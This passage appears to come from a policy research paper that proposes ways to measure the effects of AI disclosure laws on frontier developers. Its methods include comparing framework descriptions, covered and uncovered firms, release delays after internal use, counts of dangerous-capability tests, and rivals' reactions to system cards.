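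Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require developers' frameworks to describe each subject on a list "in detail." Researchers can compare how the frameworks describe those subjects with how they describe others. If only the descriptions of the listed subjects become more specific, the law probably caused the change. If the other descriptions become vaguer at the same time, developers may be saving effort or limiting their promises. Researchers need to save the current frameworks now, because developers sometimes remove old versions. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

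### Comparing covered and uncovered developers

Another approach is to compare developers above and below a law's thresholds, using their system cards and frameworks. This comparison can understate the law's effect because uncovered developers can read what covered ones publish and copy them. Suppose the law leads covered developers to have outsiders test 60 percent of their models instead of 40 percent, and uncovered developers copy them, going from 20 to 32 percent. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 8 percentage points, although the law caused a rise of 20 points in one group and 12 in the other.

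If uncovered developers are copying covered ones, they should change later. If both groups change at once, or the uncovered developers change first, the cause is more likely to be something that affected the whole industry.

Researchers could also compare Anthropic's reports on Claude models below California's computing threshold with its reports on those above it. If both are equally detailed, the legal duty probably does not determine how much Anthropic discloses about each model. This comparison requires Anthropic to say which models exceed the threshold, and it would not work for a company that keeps its computing totals secret.

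### Measuring the time from internal use to release

A disclosure duty that begins at release might encourage developers to keep models internal for longer. Testing this requires knowing when staff began using each model for real work and when customers got access. The second date is public, but the first often isn't. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Those reports could also include the date staff began using each model. A state office could publish only the median delay across companies, which would reveal little about any one of them.

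If the duty discourages release, delays should grow most for models with few likely customers. The hypothesis would be doubtful if delays grew just as much for the most profitable models, or only for models that safety staff wanted to hold back.

A second comparison is between the EU and Britain. AI companies have sometimes released models late in both places, or not at all, as Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues note in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026). Britain has similar data protection rules to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act. If delays are equally long in both places, the EU's AI disclosure duties are unlikely to be the main cause. A company might still delay both releases for convenience, so the most informative cases are models that reached Britain first.

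### Counting the tests developers run

If developers fear publishing bad results, they will probably cut back on tests for dangerous abilities more than on tests for skills that customers pay for. System cards provide some data on this, but they don't show tests that a developer never ran or chose not to mention. Auditors or evaluators working inside a company could use internal records to count unreported tests, as well as tests the developer planned and then canceled.

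The auditor would compare the two kinds of test at the same company before and after a disclosure duty begins. If testing for biological weapons keeps pace with testing for software skills, and developers continue to report alarming results, that counts against the hypothesis. A developer could run more tests less thoroughly, so besides counting tests, the auditor should record the number of attempts at each task, how much time experts spent, and whether the developer switched off safeguards.

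Reuel and colleagues' data could show whether mandatory reporting crowds out reporting on other subjects. California's law doesn't require developers to report on bias or environmental impact. If reporting on these subjects falls faster after 2026 than before, developers may be moving effort to what the law requires. If it keeps falling at the same rate, that would suggest the law made no difference.

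### Watching how rivals react to a system card

The race models predict that developers will react when they learn how close a rival is. To test this, researchers could record whether each developer brings a release forward, adds a safeguard or rewrites its framework in the weeks after a rival publishes a system card.

Studying the reactions to each system card gives more observations than comparing companies, but the reactions may overlap. If five developers each publish six system cards a year, there are 30 events. If researchers track reactions for three months after each card, about seven or eight of these periods would overlap at any time, and researchers couldn't tell which card caused which reaction. If they track reactions for two weeks, usually only about one period would be under way at a time, but they would miss slow reactions such as a new security system.

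A system card also tends to appear with a new model, so a rival may be reacting to the model rather than the card. The most useful cases are reports released separately, such as Anthropic's risk reports on internal models. Independent forecasters could predict what each report will contain, so that researchers can distinguish surprising reports from routine ones. If rivals respond the same way to both kinds, the information in the reports probably isn't driving their decisions.

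Researchers could also interview the people who make those decisions, as Reuel and colleagues did for social impacts. They could ask staff which rivals' reports they had read before a release and what they changed as a result, then check the answers against dated internal documents. Companies would probably agree only if the researchers kept their names confidential.
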